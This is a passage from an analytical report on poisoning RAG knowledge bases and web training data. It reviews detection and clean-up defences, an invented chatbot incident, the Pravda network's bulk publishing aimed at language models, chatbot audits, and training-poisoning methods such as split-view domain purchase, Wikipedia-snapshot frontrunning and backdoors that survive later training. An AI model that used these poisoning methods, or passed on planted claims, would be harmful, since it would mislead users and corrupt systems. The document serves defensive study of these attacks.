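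False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised an alarm on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, TRACE would catch 88 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 questions and raise about 13,000 false alarms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend TRACE only as a first screening step. When they gave it genuine documents that all supported the correct answer, it raised an alarm 39% of the time, although this test used only 17 questions. Like GuardRAG's filter, it has trouble distinguishing a coordinated attack from agreement among genuine documents. It may also miss an attack that uses a single document, because nothing would recur across documents.

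### When deleting the document isn't enough

The deletion tests used fixed collections in which the planted texts were the only source of the false answer. Many real systems also store their answers to common questions to save time and return them without using the retriever, so a false answer can remain after the planted texts are deleted. The operator may miss this when checking. If the operator words the question differently, the system may run a new search and answer "10", while visitors who use the usual wording still get the stored "2 p.m."

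Texts derived from the planted document are harder to find. An employee might use the chatbot to write a leaflet, or an agent might save the opening time in its notes, and the system may later retrieve either one as a source. The new text has a trustworthy author and may share no sentence with the planted page. A search for copies would miss it, but RAGForensics and RAGOrigin might find it, because they look for documents that lead to the wrong answer, whoever wrote them.

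All of this is harder if the system keeps no record of what it retrieved. The operator can run the question again, but the index may have changed since, and an attacker with access can remove the evidence, as Alparslan points out for planted table rows. Xu and colleagues list Proof-Carrying Answers, a system that attaches a cryptographic record of the evidence to each answer. Only four of the 56 defence papers in their survey mainly protect or repair the knowledge base, including Proof-Carrying Answers, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin.

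An operator whose system searches the open web can exclude a planted page from the system's results but can't delete it from the web. Other sites may also have repeated the page's claim by then, as they did with Germain's hot-dog title.

### An invented incident

Suppose a tourist office runs a chatbot that retrieves five documents per question. Every night, it copies new pages from a public wiki for visitors. The museum opens at 10 on Sundays.

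| Time | Event | Answer to visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 June | An attacker adds seven pages to the wiki, all giving 2 p.m. | 10 |
| Tuesday, 2 June | The nightly update copies them, and five of the seven fill the top five places. | 2 p.m. |
| Friday, 5 June | An employee uses the chatbot to write a weekend guide and adds it to the knowledge base. | 2 p.m. |
| Sunday, 14 June | A visitor arrives at 2 p.m., learns that the museum has been open since 10, and reports the answer. | 2 p.m. |
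| Monday, 15 June, 9:00 | The operator finds the five pages in the retrieval log and deletes them, along with their index entries. | 2 p.m., from a stored answer |
| 9:15 | The operator clears the stored answers, but the other two planted pages and the guide have moved into the top five. | 2 p.m. |
| 9:40 | The operator searches further down the ranking, deletes the two pages and corrects the guide. | 10 |
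| Tuesday, 16 June | The nightly update copies the seven pages from the wiki again. | 2 p.m. |
| An hour later | The operator deletes them, clears the stored answers and blocks the wiki until its editors have removed the pages. | 10 |

The first repair took 40 minutes, but the chatbot had been giving the wrong time for 13 days. If 20 people a day asked about Sundays, about 260 got the wrong answer before the operator acted. Deleting the pages doesn't undo any wasted trips, and the office can warn only the people whose contact details it has. The delay hardly matters for a museum visit, but it could be serious for a question about the dose of a medicine.

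### What a successful deletion says about the attack

No one changed or replaced the model during this incident. It produced the right answer once the last false text was gone, as the evasion view predicts. The RAGOrigin experiments are the best direct evidence for this prediction, since deleting the identified texts almost eliminated every attack without retraining.

This counts against a strong form of the first view, that a planted document does to a system what poisoned training does to its weights. It counts less against the claim that the knowledge base is a kind of training set, because deleting bad examples also repairs a poisoned nearest-neighbour classifier. The clean-up also resembles work on a dataset, since the operator searches a stored collection for bad entries, removes them and looks for whoever supplied them. In an ordinary evasion attack, the hostile input often disappears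 with the request.

Planted documents can also be persistent. If the tourist office had replaced its language model on 10 June, it would have removed any backdoor in the old weights, but the new model would have read the same five planted pages. Fendley and colleagues define persistence in terms of what survives changes to a model, and a planted document can survive all of them. An operator who doesn't know where the fault lies can test for this by asking the question once without the suspect documents and once with a different model. If removing the documents corrects the error and changing the model doesn't, the fault is probably not in the weights.

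## When text planted for retrieval enters training data

The tourist office in the invented incident could fix its chatbot by deleting pages because the false opening time was never in the model's weights. But the wiki was public, so a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, could have copied the seven planted pages before the editors removed them, and a developer might then train a later model on them. The pages would then belong both to D, the collection that a retriever searches, and to D₀, the new model's training data.

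### From web page to training set

Many developers build their training sets from Common Crawl, a public web archive that releases roughly 2 billion pages each month. A planted page can affect a model only if it gets into such an archive, passes the developer's filters, is not removed as a duplicate, and makes up a large enough share of the final training data.

A website's design can determine whether its text gets into Common Crawl's archive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, examines the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The sites give crawlers a sitemap, which is a list of pages to collect. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It was much less successful at archiving Glassbridge, a group of websites that spread Chinese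 state media, because most Glassbridge articles appear only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts, so it archived empty pages. A search engine that runs scripts could still index the articles, so a page can be available for retrieval without its text entering training data through Common Crawl.

Honest publishers can make an attacker's job easier by blocking crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for state media in FineWeb, a family of training datasets made from Common Crawl, counting both editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT. The controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets opting out of crawling. State media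 of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but on a topic that few other sites cover, losing the independent pages could matter a lot.

Developers then filter what the crawler collected, and can discard badly written text or block whole domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data for a multilingual model, partly because of the network that the Pravda sites belong to. But a domain filter misses a claim that has moved to another site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes cited Pravda sites as sources. A filter for bad writing probably won't catch fluent false sentences, for the same reason that perplexity filters miss most of them in a RAG system.

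Removing duplicates limits how much an attacker gains from repetition, but FineWeb removes them only within each crawl. It would keep one copy of twelve identical false pages found in the same crawl, but may keep twelve copies of a single false page collected by twelve monthly crawls. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would cut the 118 million state-media articles that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb to 58 million. Translations are also hard to remove, because a program that compares wording won't recognise an article in Finnish as a copy of one in French.

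Finally, developers can give some sources more weight by training on them several times, so a false sentence in Wikipedia may influence a model more than the same sentence on an unknown website. One persistent publisher can also more easily supply a large share of the training text in a language with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones.

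### One close match or many repetitions

Retrieval rewards a page that closely matches a question, while training rewards a claim that appears often enough for the model to learn it.

| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | One or a few pages in the top k | Enough copies or versions left after filtering |
| What competes with the planted text | Other pages about the same question | Everything in the training data that bears on the claim |
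| When it takes effect | When the index updates, sometimes within a day | When a developer releases a model trained on it |
| How long it lasts | As long as the page stays in the index | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it |

The same text can poison both retrieval and training if it is public, stays online and makes a claim that few other pages contradict, as in a data void. The black-box texts from *PoisonedRAG* might also work in training, because they read like ordinary web text. But five texts per question would be very few against a well-known fact, and Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents applies to triggers, not to false claims about facts.

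Other planted texts suit only retrieval or only training. A training-data quality filter would probably discard gibberish optimised for a retriever. Public crawlers never reach a page in a company's private store, although the page may enter a training set if the company later fine-tunes a model on its files. Conversely, a model might learn in training a claim spread thinly over thousands of pages, even if none of those pages matches a user's question closely enough to be retrieved.

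### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models through web pages. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites that copy articles from Russian media and Telegram channels, often in automatic translation. Ten randomly sampled sites published an average of 213 articles each in 48 hours, from which the researchers estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The true number was probably higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days.

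Hardly anyone read them. That site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and scrolling often failed. The researchers inferred that the sites were meant for machines and called the technique "LLM grooming", meaning publishing text in bulk so that language models absorb it.

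This is reasonable evidence of intent but weak evidence of effect. The researchers also considered other motives, such as saturating the web so that people see the same claim in several places. They noted that developers rarely disclose how they build their training sets, so outsiders could not tell whether such heavily duplicated text would be kept.

A week later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported a test of ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.55% of their answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", while Gizmodo wrote that the articles "are now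 incorporated into" the models. The first describes retrieval and the second suggests training, but the repetition rate can't be used to tell which led a chatbot to repeat a false claim.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. A Pravda site appeared as a source in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, but only four of those used it to support the false claim.

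The two audits used different prompts. NewsGuard uses neutral prompts, leading ones that assume the false claim is true, and "malign" ones that request propaganda. It defends the last two kinds in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, saying that real users also have assumptions or bad intentions. That is fair, but a rate that includes these prompts doesn't measure how often an ordinary user sees a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, and that it counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

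They attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard and led to 14 of the 34 citations. Another five closely matched obscure Pravda stories and led to the other 20. The three prompts about widely debunked claims led to none. They argue that if grooming worked, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

But we would also expect this pattern from planted documents in a RAG system, which do best where they have little competition. Planting may therefore depend on data voids. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites translate almost everything and don't concentrate on neglected topics. This is a good argument about the network's strategy, but the user gets the same wrong answer whether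 or not the publisher meant to fill the void.

Citations also measure only retrieval. A model could repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anyone, so a low citation rate is no evidence against grooming through training data. A better reason to doubt that the 2025 chatbots had learned much from Pravda's own pages is that Common Crawl had archived only 37 of the network's English articles by November 2024, a few months before both audits. The chatbots might still have learned the same claims from RT or another outlet that the network copies, or from a developer's own crawl.

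### Later audits

The rate at which chatbots repeated false news in general was still above 28% when NewsGuard tested eleven of them in January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the 33% for Pravda claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) had linked the problem to chatbots gaining web access and declining fewer questions.

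In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude on ten pro-Kremlin claims in late April. Claude repeated false claims in response to 3 of 20 neutral or leading prompts (15%) and 2 of 10 malign ones, citing RT or Pravda sites. In one case, it wrongly confirmed that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian deserters in France. NewsGuard presents the 15% rate as a sharp increase, but one fewer false answer would have made it 10%.

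All ten claims had circulated since January 2026, so a model released by April had little or no time to learn them in training. Together with the citations, this strongly suggests that the claims came from retrieval. Marc Faddoul of the non-profit AI Forensics suggested to NewsGuard that press coverage may have worsened the problem, because articles that warn about Pravda sites often link to them and search engines treat links as a sign of importance.

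Two other audits from 2026 looked at the language of the question. The research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, and Euronews (2026) reports that the language affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation. Language could matter through retrieval, because a question in Russian may bring up different pages, or through training, because the question also draws on whatever the model learned from Russian text.

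Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four open models that share a base model but differ in their later training. When asked in Russian about Russian wartime narratives, the model adapted for Ukrainian speakers was the least resistant to those narratives and the model adapted for Russian speakers was the most resistant. Most people would guess the reverse from the training material, which is a good reason not to use the source of a model's training text to infer what the model learned.

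### Turning the search off

A false answer from a search-connected chatbot, M(q, R(q; D)), depends on both the model's weights and the retrieved pages. An auditor can separate their effects by asking the same model the same question with search turned off, which gives M(q, ∅).

| With search | Without search | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false claim | Rejects it or doesn't know | Retrieved pages caused the error |
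| Repeats it | Repeats it | The weights are enough to cause it, and retrieval may add to it |
| Rejects it | Repeats it | The weights contain the error, and retrieved pages correct it |

The middle row needs a control because a model may accept a claim it has never encountered if the question is leading. An auditor should also ask about invented claims that nobody has published. If the model accepts those as often as the Pravda claims, the wording of the question is enough to explain its answers.

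Neither Alyukov and colleagues nor Marchl and colleagues report a comparison with search off. Both tested chatbots as ordinary users encounter them, which is the right way to measure exposure but doesn't identify the cause of the errors. Even a clear result from such a comparison would show only that the error is in the weights, not which website it came from.

### Evidence for the training route

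*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to get text into a training set that are more direct than waiting for a crawler. In one, "split-view" poisoning, the attacker buys lapsed domains that a published dataset lists, as in NIST's example, and replaces the pages. The list often stays unchanged for years, and the attacker can favour cheap domains that host many of the listed pages.

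The other method, "frontrunning", requires control of the text for only a few minutes. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its articles, and the program that makes them visits the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when it will copy a given article and insert a false sentence just before. An editor may soon remove the sentence from the live site, but it stays in the snapshot. A RAG system that uses the snapshot as its knowledge base could retrieve the sentence for years, whereas a chatbot that searches the live site would hardly ever retrieve it.

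Text that gets into a dataset may not affect the finished chatbot, because developers train a model further before they release it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether poison survives this further training. The researchers altered 0.1% of the initial training data to make the model do one of four things: produce useless output, reveal its context, comply with harmful requests or change what it claims about the world. All the attacks survived except the one involving harmful requests. The useless-output attack still worked when only 0.001% of the data was altered.

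These are controlled experiments, and 0.1% is a lot of text. The English part of FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens, so 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, or 30 million articles of 500 tokens each. That is about eight times the Pravda network's estimated yearly output. This comparison may exaggerate how hard poisoning is, since the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share, at least for attacks that use a trigger.

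Later training can also weaken the poison. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on models that already had a backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 training examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and in the smaller Pythia model its success rate fell almost to zero. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that ordinary text about AI systems in the initial training data affected how models behaved after later training, and that further fine-tuning on harmless material didn't undo this. A backdoor may be easier to train away than a general disposition, but the experiments differ too much to be sure.

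The DFRLab audit documents a case outside the laboratory. In January 2023, RT published an article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When researchers gave the article's opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the model completed the article almost word for word. They used a base model, which only continues text, because a chatbot's later training can hide what it has memorised.

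DFRLab tested whether Llama could recite an article when given its first sentence, but didn't test whether it would assert the article's claims when a user asked a question. Archiving a page also didn't guarantee that the model would memorise it. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Reliable Russian News, and the same method recovered none of them. DFRLab couldn't run a useful test on Pravda articles because most of them appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023. It predicts that they will "almost certainly" skew later models, but has not shown this.

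The strongest evidence of an effect on answers comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In Li and colleagues' summary, Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that further training on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author, reports that newer models complete phrases from these media more often than the models in the original study.

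Governments publish most of this material in enormous quantities for human readers. The results show that web text can change a model's answers through training, but not that an outsider could do the same with a few hundred pages. Chatbots' retrieval of Pravda text and Common Crawl's collection of it are both documented, but an effect on any model's weights is still feared rather than documented.

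### One document, two attacks

Li and colleagues took articles from training datasets and gave them to models as retrieved documents. Articles from a country's state media moved the models' answers about territorial disputes towards that country's claims. The same article can thus influence one model as context and another as training data, without further action by its publisher.

Under NIST's definitions, a page with a false opening time is a case of indirect prompt injection when a chatbot retrieves it and of data poisoning when a developer trains on it, even though the text and its author are the same. The label therefore has to describe a use of the page rather than the page itself, and a page can have several uses at once.

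The evasion view assumes a fixed model, which is true of the chatbot that reads the page today but not of a later model trained on the page. The poisoning view can describe both stages as corruption of a stored collection, but it then needs another term for the change in the weights, which outlasts the page. On the third view, a planted command loses most of its effect in training, while a false claim remains a false claim. During initial training, the model learns to predict the command like any other text, and there are no operator or user instructions for it to override.

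The two routes could also reinforce each other. In the earlier example of a model that weighs evidence perfectly, the model's memory gave odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true answer. A planted page that counted 50 to 1 for the false answer reduced those odds to 20 to 1. If training on similar pages had already reduced the memory's odds to 10 to 1, the same page would make the odds 5 to 1 in favour of the false answer. Defences such as TrustRAG and AstuteRAG compare retrieved documents with the model's own knowledge, so they would be checking the planted page against knowledge that other planted pages had helped to form.
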